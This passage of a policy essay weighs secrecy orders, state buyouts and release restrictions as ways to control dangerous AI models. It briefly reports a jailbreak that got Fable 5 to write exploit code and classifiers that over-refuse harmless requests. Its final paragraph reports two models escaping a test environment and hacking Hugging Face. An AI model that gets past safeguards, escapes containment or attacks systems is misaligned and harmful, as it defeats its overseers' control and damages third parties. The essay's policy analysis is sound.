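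A secrecy order on the discoveries would be much narrower than these rules. It would keep a known weakness from attackers while letting the companies look for other weaknesses, so that defenders could replace weak systems in time. Clearances would restrict who may do the research, and critics told Reuters that many of the companies' foreign staff would have to stop working on it, even on projects they had started themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

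The informal approach gave the companies time to warn the government and may have kept the details from attackers. But it has no published test, fixed end or appeal, and the public couldn't tell how serious the danger was. Johnson describes speculation that the encryption behind much of the internet had failed completely. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. A formal process could have required officials to publish a short, accurate description of the danger with the order, though naming the affected systems would have shown attackers where to look.

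### Why the Act barely reaches AI

The government had to ask because the Invention Secrecy Act gave it little power to order secrecy. US patent law does not protect abstract mathematics, so a weakness in a cipher would not normally appear in a patent application. Most AI models would not appear in one either, because their developers rely on trade secrets. The Act does not apply to a company that publishes a model's weights without seeking a patent.

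Even if a developer did file for a patent, a secrecy order would give the state only partial control over its model. Suppose Larkfield, whose model finds software flaws, applied to patent one of its training techniques. The order would cover the technique described in the application but not the model's weights, and Larkfield could keep selling access to the model as long as it did not reveal the technique.

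### What an AI secrecy order would need

Congress would first need a different trigger. The most practical is probably a duty to report when tests show that a model has a listed dangerous ability, or when a model has found something dangerous to publish. The discoveries of 2026 show why the law would need both triggers. A company could keep its model private and still publish a finding that weakens encryption everywhere. Larkfield would have to report before it released the model or showed it to the five outside security firms. Congress would also have to penalize companies for hiding results, or they would have a reason not to run the tests.

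The list would also have to be public, at least in outline. The Patent Office can screen applications against secret criteria because inventors file with it anyway, whereas an AI developer has to know what to report. US practice is moving away from such openness. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

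Choosing the reviewer is harder. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models against attack. But the NSA also spies, so it could want to keep a software flaw or weak cipher secret in order to exploit it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert whom Wheatley quotes, says outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is making the NSA's decisions. A better arrangement would let the NSA test the model and give evidence, but leave the decision to a panel that includes outside scientists and people responsible for defending hospitals, banks and power companies. Anthropic has already used outside reviewers without a legal order, showing its lattice results to independent cryptographers before publishing them.

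The law would need a deadline for the decision and an end date for the order. Six months is tolerable for a patent application, but if jhallard is right about how fast models age, an AI developer could lose its lead in that time. Thirty days would be more reasonable. If the panel had not ruled by then, the developer could go ahead.

The patent record suggests that yearly renewal by the agency that asked for secrecy barely limits how long an order lasts. An order could instead expire on a date tied to when the danger is fixed, and only the panel could extend it, on fresh evidence. For Larkfield, that might be when software makers have fixed the flaws its model found. In cryptography, the date would depend heavily on whose repairs count. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems done by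 the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035. An order that waited for the last of these would run for more than eight years.

An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce would be a weak check, since the Secretary serves in the same administration that wants secrecy. A judge with a security clearance could hear the case in private, with a cleared lawyer for the developer, and require the government to prove the danger. The judge would have to rule within weeks, or the appeal would be of little use to a company whose model is losing its lead. The developer would also need a way to claim compensation, as inventors have under the present Act.

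None of this solves the problem of two developers finding the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered their weaknesses separately, so an order binding only one would have left the other free to publish. Officials could serve a matching order on each company that reported the finding, but each new recipient would learn from it that the discovery was real and that someone else probably had it. If dozens of developers were close to the same ability, the orders would begin to resemble classification of the whole field.

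### Secret inventions across borders

British law would suit some dangerous models better than the American Act, because it covers threats to public safety as well as national security. Under the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can restrict publication of an application on either ground. A model that could help a criminal make a poison might meet the public-safety test even if no foreign state was involved. A minister must reconsider any restriction within nine months of filing and then at least once a year.

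NATO members have agreed since 1960 to protect one another's secret inventions. An inventor under a secrecy order at home can, with permission, apply for a patent in another member country without the details becoming public there. The United States has separate agreements with Britain and other allies. Nine of the American orders issued in fiscal 2024 covered inventions of foreign origin. But these arrangements also start with a patent application, and they do not include China. According to Wheatley, some experts think China's best models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones.

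## The case for paying developers to give up dangerous models

Supporters of a buyout would have the state and the developer agree on a price before the developer gives up a dangerous model. In return for payment, the developer would hand over or delete the weights, say who else had copies, and promise not to build the model again. A secrecy order, by contrast, binds a developer that may want to resist it and leaves compensation to be settled later.

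One argument for paying developers is that it encourages them to disclose dangers, which they usually discover before anyone else. A developer that expects a ban has a reason to keep quiet, but a fair price would give it a reason to come forward and help officials find stray copies. A willing seller is also unlikely to sue. Payment respects the developer's property too. Everyone benefits when a hazard is removed, so taxpayers would share the cost instead of leaving it to one company's shareholders. Finally, payment preserves the incentive to fund research, because investors in ambitious models would know that they would get their money back if one turned out to be too dangerous to sell.

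The best-developed plan for buying inventions comes from economics, and its purpose was to spread them.

### Kremer's patent auction

Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed that governments buy patents, mainly on medicines, and let everyone use them. A patent holder can charge a monopoly price, so some people go without a drug that would be cheap to make. The holder also earns less than the invention is worth to society. From earlier studies, Kremer estimated that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. His estimate rises to 2.5 times after counting the sales that monopoly prices prevent, and to about 3.3 times for original work, because companies spend part of their research money copying one another.

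A state that paid the full social value would encourage the right amount of research. But officials don't know that value, and inventors would exaggerate it, so Kremer would get the information from other companies:

1. An inventor who wants to sell puts the patent up for auction, and companies submit sealed bids.
2. The state uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, which is the profit an owner could expect from it.
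3. The state offers the inventor a fixed multiple of that value. The inventor can refuse and keep the patent.
4. If the inventor accepts, the state usually puts the patent in the public domain, and the bidders pay nothing.
5. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and pays the second-highest bid.

The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. Without them, no bidder would ever have to pay, so a company could bid any amount. Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, a company that bids less than it thinks the patent is worth lowers its chance of winning without lowering the price it would pay.

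Kremer suggests basing the state's offer on the third-highest bid:

Price = M × Y × Z × (third-highest bid)

Z is the usual ratio of the highest bid to the third-highest, Y is the usual ratio of a patent's private value to the highest bid, and M is the ratio of the patent's social value to its private value. Suppose three companies bid $120 million, $110 million and $100 million for a drug patent. If Z is 1.2, Y is 1 and M is 2, the state offers 2 × 1 × 1.2 × $100 million, or $240 million. An inventor who expected to earn $120 million from the patent would accept. If the state resells one in ten of the patents it buys, there is a 90 percent chance that any company can make the drug and a 10 percent chance that the highest bidder gets the patent for $110 million. On average, the purchase costs the state $229 million.

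The main weakness is that the inventor could bribe companies to inflate their bids. A bidder would probably never have to pay the inflated bid, but the inventor would always collect the higher price. In this example, raising the third-highest bid to $150 million would bring the inventor another $120 million. Basing the price on the third-highest bid helps because the inventor would have to bribe three companies instead of one.

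Kremer made the sale voluntary because governments have cheated inventors. In 1802, Eli Whitney sold South Carolina the rights to the cotton gin for $50,000. A year later, the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid, and had Whitney arrested, though the legislature reversed the decision in 1804. An AI developer could reasonably fear similar treatment once it had told officials what its model could do.

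France treated Louis Daguerre better. He had invented the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and offered to sell the instructions to one buyer for 200,000 francs or to at least 100 subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but nobody accepted. In July 1839, the French government bought the patent for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Daguerre and 4,000 for his partner, with half as much for their widows. It then let anyone use the process, except in England, where the process stayed under patent. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other people were improving the chemistry and the lenses.

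The French purchase is encouraging for AI in one way, because the state obtained a technique that its inventor might otherwise have kept as a trade secret. But the benefits Kremer describes came from publishing the technique, and the buyer of a dangerous model would want to prevent publication.

### Buying a model in order to shelve it

The auction depends on bidders knowing what they are bidding for. Bidders for a drug can read its trial results, but bidders for Larkfield's model would want to test whether it really finds flaws in hospital software, and each test would show more people what the model can do. The random sales would be even worse because they would occasionally give a dangerous model to the highest bidder, but if the state cancelled them, bidders would have no reason to bid honestly.

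Kremer acknowledges that the auction is unsuitable where there are too few bidders or where patents don't protect inventions well. Both conditions apply to the most advanced AI models. In those cases, he would have the state pay according to how much people use the invention after the buyout. This method also fails for a shelved model, because nobody uses it after the buyout.

The price would also need a different basis. Kremer's multiple reflects the benefits an invention brings to other people, but the public gains from shelving a model only if the harm avoided is greater than the benefits lost. Suppose Larkfield expects to earn $2 billion from its model, users would gain another $1 billion, and releasing it carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $10 billion. The state could pay up to $9 billion and still leave the public better off, while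 Larkfield should accept anything over $2 billion. A perfect auction would reveal only the $2 billion. The most the state should pay depends on an official's guess about the chance of disaster. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, the expected harm is only $1 billion, and the state shouldn't buy the model at any price Larkfield would accept.

Shelving a model also leaves demand for it unmet. Once anyone could use Daguerre's process for free, a competitor had little to gain by selling a similar one. But if the state withdrew Larkfield's model, the hospitals and software makers that wanted it would look for another supplier. Kremer cites a study in which competitors had imitated 60 percent of a sample of patented inventions within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost on average. A buyout meant to remove an ability from the market could make it more profitable for a rival to develop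 it.

### When danger raises the price

A developer that knew the state would pay up to $9 billion would not settle for $2 billion. If the price rises with the expected harm, developers can make money by increasing it.

Suppose a company is choosing between building a safe model and a dangerous one. The safe model would cost $1 billion to train and bring in $1.5 billion, for a profit of $0.5 billion. The dangerous model would cost $1.2 billion to train and bring in $2 billion if the company could sell it, but its expected harm is $50 billion. The table shows what the company would make by building the dangerous model and selling it to the state.

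| How the state sets the price | Payment | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the harm avoided | $5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| What the model would have earned | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Training cost plus 10 percent | $1.32 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Training cost only | $1.2 billion | Nothing |

If the state pays a tenth of the harm avoided, the dangerous model is more than seven times as profitable as the safe one, and doubling the danger would bring in another $5 billion. The company could get a larger payment without setting out to build a weapon, either by spending less on removing harmful abilities during training or by showing officials only the most alarming test results.

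If the state pays what the model would have earned, the company makes no more than it could already expect from customers, but it no longer risks a regulator's ban or lawsuits from victims, so the dangerous project still becomes more attractive. Only the two prices based on cost make the safe project the better choice.

### Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Governments have already paid companies according to the harm they avoided. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate roughly 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Each credit stood for one ton of carbon dioxide, and a factory received 11,700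 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it destroyed, according to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*. The equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run.

The payments far exceeded the costs. According to *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013), a presentation by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, European companies spent €1.8 billion between 2008 and 2010 on credits for destruction that had cost €25.6 million. The European Commission estimated that the credits earned up to 78 times what the projects cost to build and run, in a document reprinted by EUbusiness as *Emissions Trading* (2010).

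Some factories seem to have produced waste in order to earn credits for destroying it. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant, during periods when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it. One plant sharply cut or even stopped refrigerant production once it reached its limit on credits.

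The evidence from Russia, which took part in a similar scheme, is stronger. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined plants that destroyed the greenhouse gases HFC-23 and SF6. All of them increased their waste to unprecedented levels once more waste could earn more credits. Three large projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of useful production before the credits to 16.9 percent afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million too many credits.

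However, the larger scheme in developing countries may have done better than its reputation suggests. Munnings and colleagues compared 12 projects in China and Mexico with forecasts of what the factories would have emitted without credits. In the case they consider most likely, the factories received credits for about 5,900 tons of HFC-23 they would never have emitted, but also destroyed about 5,900 tons without receiving credits. The regulators had set cautious limits, and the factories made so much on each credit that they took part anyway. If this forecast is right, the buyers paid far too much but got the reductions they paid for. Under other forecasts, the result ranged from a net increase of 147 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to a net decrease of 555 million.

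The gains did not last once the money stopped. The European Union adopted a ban on the credits in June 2011, effective from May 2013 (IISD 2011). *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues 2020) used air samples from around the world to estimate that emissions fell from 13,300 tons in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the credits. Emissions rose to 14,500 tons in 2014 as the scheme ended, and to a record 15,900 tons in 2018, although China and India had announced measures that should have nearly eliminated their emissions. UNEP (2026) puts emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tons, only a small part of which known sources explain.

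Scientists caught the discrepancy because HFC-23 stays in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A state that paid a developer to delete a model would have no comparable way to detect a hidden copy.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to pay only what it costs to remove the hazard. The European Commission raised this option for HFC-23, and Munnings and colleagues think direct funding this way would be cheaper than credits. But deleting a file costs almost nothing, so for AI the relevant cost would be the money spent on training. The company in the table could earn $2 billion from customers, so it would refuse an offer of $1.2 billion. It would accept only if the state could also forbid it to release the model, which would make the sale involuntary. Investors would lose too, because they fund many failures for each success, and a price that covered one model's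 training would pay for none of the failures. A low price weakens two of the main arguments for a buyout, respect for property and the reward for research.

A cut-off date would limit payment to models that already existed when the state announced its offer. Under a similar rule in the carbon scheme, factories needed at least three years of operation between 2001 and 2004 to qualify, so nobody could build a new one just to collect credits. But regulators announced the program in 2003 and based each factory's limit on its output through 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that managers used the interval to increase their waste. A cut-off for AI should therefore fall before the announcement.

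Even a well-chosen cutoff date leaves out new sources of danger. Stanley and colleagues attribute part of the rise in emissions after 2012 to newly built factories that did not destroy all their waste. The same problem would arise faster in AI, because developers replace their models within months. The state could make a second offer, but developers would then expect a third and might build models to qualify for it.

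The remaining remedy is to ban the developer from rebuilding the model and require it to return the money if it does. Otherwise Larkfield could sell the state a similar model every year. The contract should also cover everything needed to recreate the model, so that Larkfield can't sell the weights first and the training recipe later. Kremer describes a similar problem with patents. If two inventions are worth $100 million each on their own but $1 billion together, each adds $900 million once the other is free to use. A state that bought them separately could pay close to $1.8 billion, before any multiple, for a pair worth $1 billion. Kremer proposes that the state buy such inventions together.

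But rebuilding would be hard to define. Larkfield's next coding assistant might be able to find software flaws even if nobody intended it to. A strict ban could force Larkfield out of much of its business, and Larkfield would demand payment for that too.

Together, these rules make a buyout reasonable in a narrow case, where the developer trained the model before any offer existed, did not expect it to be dangerous, and could not lawfully release it. The money would then buy the developer's cooperation without much encouraging others to build dangerous models. A standing offer to buy any sufficiently dangerous model would repeat the mistake made with the Russian factories.

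### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

A contract with Larkfield does not restrict developers who never signed one. Climate policy has the same problem with countries outside a treaty. If members burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more, while if members mine less, the price rises and other countries mine more. According to *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012), most estimates suggest that increases elsewhere cancel 5 to 25 percent of the members' cuts.

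Harstad proposes that the treaty members buy the foreign coal deposits that are most expensive to mine and leave them unused. If coal sells for $100 a ton and a deposit costs $95 a ton to mine, its owner gives up only $5 a ton by selling the rights. Once the members control these deposits, a small rise in the price of coal no longer brings new foreign mines into production. The members can then reduce their own mining without other countries making up the difference. In Harstad's model, this trade leads to the same efficient result as full cooperation would, and a lease may work as well as a purchase. Conservation groups have made similar deals. In 1987, two of them paid $100,000 for Bolivian foreign debt with a face value of $650,000, and Bolivia agreed in return to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

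By the same argument, a state would do best to buy dangerous AI models that earn their owners little. A foreign company about to publish a model's weights for free might accept a modest sum to keep them private, even if the model could do enormous harm. The state would get much more safety for its money than by buying a highly profitable model.

The comparison with coal fails on supply, because a developer can create a model in order to sell it and can keep a copy after the sale. Neither is possible with coal deposits, which Harstad stresses are tangible, well defined and possible to protect. Data centers are more like coal deposits, since a state could lease one, leave it idle and send inspectors to check. But chipmakers can produce more chips, and buying up computing capacity would raise its price and encourage them to do so.

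### Buying the whole company

A state that bought an entire company would get every copy of the dangerous model the company held, along with its training methods and its contracts with staff. It also wouldn't have to set a separate price for the model. Several Americans proposed public ownership of AI companies in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than safety.

Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decided the companies were not worth owning, which has not happened. Congress would then run their research as national laboratories, and public bodies would operate the data centers like local water or power utilities. Executives and investors would get no windfall, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The plan is closer to rescuing failed companies than to buying out dangerous models. It has some bearing on safety, because they want public laboratories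 to stop racing one another and stop pursuing AI that replaces people. But they also want the models to be open, which would be a serious mistake for a model like Larkfield's.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that the largest AI companies would give 50 percent of their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. The fund would vote the shares, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans. The companies would receive nothing in return, which invites a constitutional challenge. Three days after the announcement, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of partnership "a beautiful thing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already privately suggested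 a government stake to officials. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

Both plans are mainly about sharing wealth. The administration's safety measure that week was a separate executive order, which asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. Public shareholders could vote to stop a dangerous release, and Sanders's fund would have enough votes to influence the decision. But a fund with half the shares would lose $1 billion a year by shelving a model that would earn $2 billion a year, and the citizens who received its dividends might object.

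Buying a company also doesn't secure the people who make it valuable. Schneier and Sanders write that advanced models "depreciate within months", and jhallard, the former AI company engineer, expects much the same of a seized one. The few researchers who could build a successor are free to join a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many are already rich, so higher pay may not keep them. In jhallard's imagined takeover, three or four senior people leave within a month, the remaining staff work more slowly, and investors and customers leave too. The state then controls a company that is no longer among the leaders. jhallard notes that even Meta had not regained a leading position by offering researchers tens of millions of dollars.

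This objection matters less if the state only wants to shelve a model. A model that is losing commercial value should also get cheaper to buy. Researchers who share the state's fear of the model might prefer a buyout to a release. The harder problem is that researchers who leave could rebuild the model elsewhere.

jhallard's own essay offers the best reply for a state that does want to use the technology. AI companies are trying to automate their research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. jhallard does not know how far automation will go and thinks the last 50 people might keep their leverage indefinitely. Automation would make a company easier to take over, but it would also reduce the number of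 people needed to rebuild a model the state had paid to shelve.

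## The case for restricting release while leaving models in private hands

A state worried about misuse of a dangerous model can restrict its release without owning it. Supporters of this approach would leave the weights, staff and profits with the developer, and give the state a say over who may use the model. Officials could test it before release, require a license to serve certain customers, or order the developer to withdraw it. Researchers could still publish their methods.

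If the government restricts a model's release but leaves it in private hands, nobody has to price the model or persuade its engineers to work for the government, and Congress doesn't have to decide which AI methods to make secret. Officials who restrict the wrong model can lift the restriction, whereas a company that loses its staff and customers in a government takeover may never get them back. A restriction can also block anonymous customers while letting hospitals that need the model keep using it, which they couldn't do if it were deleted.

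### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

AI companies already restrict some of their own releases. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess each version, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic was more cautious in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its Mythos model, which it shared with select partners rather than the public, The Information reported. The partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using the model in cyber defense. In early June, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

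On June 9, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to organizations that already had Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because defenders need some of the abilities that Fable 5 blocks.

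A developer can begin a staged release as soon as its tests reveal a danger, without waiting for a law. But the developer chooses who gets access first, and it can drop the policy if it starts losing customers to a competitor's release. A purely voluntary scheme leaves the company to settle the questions raised in RUSI's analysis about who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded parties have.

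### The June shutdown

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

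On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license for any export or transfer of either model, including access by any foreign person, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A customer soon sued, and lawyers dispute whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

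Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger. It called the jailbreak narrow, and later reported that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

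Anthropic had reason to play down the finding, and Rasser warns against assuming that the company's claims are correct. But if they are, the order took a model away from its users while attackers could still get the same ability elsewhere. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives told the government that the order had also deprived defenders of the best models.

On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standard the Commerce Department had applied, whether other models had the same ability, what would end the restriction, and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, later told a House committee that other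 agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The two models returned on different terms. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected organizations, as before the shutdown. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, so officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the formal controls ended.

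*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic didn't do so. Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it refuses harmless coding requests more often.

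Supporters of release restrictions can point out that the government got a fix and a promise of cooperation within 18 days, without acquiring anything. It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. That depends on whether Amazon had found something attackers couldn't get from other models, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party checked this.

In late June, White House officials requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. After further government tests, OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop*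 (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

### The executive order and the August framework

The official was relying on an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2, ten days before the shutdown. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

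1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
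4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

A disclaimer says that part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for AI models. But the disclaimer covers only that part, so it did not stop Lutnick from using export law. The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that can design a biological virus but can't attack a computer could fall outside it. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that.

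The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer can decline to join any voluntary scheme. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would also make those systems attractive to spies.

In early August, the White House announced that it had finished the detailed framework on time but would not release it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at a White House meeting on August 4. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who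 used them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials wanted versions as close to launch as possible.

Open-weight models are exempt, although officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The June shutdown worked because Anthropic could switch off a hosted model within hours. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so a review before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If Larkfield planned to publish its weights, it could skip the review, while a competitor selling supervised access to a similar model would be expected to wait.

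The test and the threshold are classified. The White House has also kept the rest of the framework private, though it is unclassified. Conner noted that in mid-October outsiders still did not know whether the framework restricted sharing models with foreign governments. The legal group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the government's legal justification, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

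### Secret tests and secret models

Restricting a model's release is legally very different from classifying it. The framework keeps the government's test secret but lets the developer reveal what it knows, which classification would forbid. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order on the day it arrived and described the jailbreak. If Fable 5 had been a state secret, Anthropic's staff could have gone to prison for that. The restrictions have also been short. GPT-5.6 was limited to approved customers for about two weeks, while defense agencies renew nearly all patent secrecy orders every year.

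But the two can feel similar to a company planning its next model. The company cannot tell during training whether the model will cross the threshold, and it cannot effectively challenge a result without knowing how officials reached it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing advanced models before release is reasonable, but distinguishes a governance process from mere discretion. A process has published thresholds, fixed time limits, written reasons and an appeal. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework has only a time limit, and De Mooy points out that nobody has said when it starts or what happens when it runs out.

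A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet has a reliable safety test for the government to hide. The columnist sees the framework's real use as giving officials early notice of new abilities, including ones they might use for attack or defense and would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide test questions and results, but not to hide who must submit a model or how to appeal.

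De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. An AI rule could similarly publish a threshold for the computing used in training as a first screen. A bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a developer can stay under the threshold and then make the model more dangerous with cheap further training, so officials would still need to test what it can do. The European Union's AI Office can already demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, and RUSI stresses that it does so under a published statute.

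### Proposals for a permanent system

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out how. Rasser proposes a new agency that would review every developer's advanced models under the same process, with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against capture by industry. Rasser argues that even if Amazon's evidence was sound, the government had no trusted way to check it and no remedy suited to the size of the problem. This argument doesn't depend on whether the June order was retaliation against Anthropic.

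Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three is law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

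| Proposal | Who decides | On what basis | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Approval before an advanced model's release | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies | Block a model, limit how fast abilities grow, hold developers liable |
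| Rasser | New review agency | A standard security evaluation for all developers | Emergency measures in proportion to the risk |
| Amodei | The government | Mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies | Block risky training |

The plans also work on different timescales. Rasser's emergency powers are meant for a problem like Amazon's jailbreak, where officials may have only days. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, long enough for developers to replace their models several times. Amodei would have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

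A rule that requires approval, like the MONITOR Act's, can become an indefinite ban if the regulator never has to answer. De Mooy would therefore let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Officials could approve the model, attach conditions, limit its users, delay it for a set time or restrict it, but they would have to give written reasons in every case. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would add court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction.

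If models are released by default when a review deadline passes, the public could get a dangerous model because reviewers ran out of time. Supporters could reply that an emergency power covers this case, and that officials who can delay without giving reasons have little incentive to finish their tests. This reply is persuasive for hosted models, which a developer can still withdraw. It is much weaker for open weights, because they can't be withdrawn and a regulator would need to be more confident of the model's safety before the deadline passed.

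### Models too dangerous for their developers to keep

All release restrictions rely on a model being reasonably safe while its developer holds it. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face attributed 17,600 hacking actions over five days to the models. A rule on who may buy access to a model would not have stopped the models, because no customer was involved.

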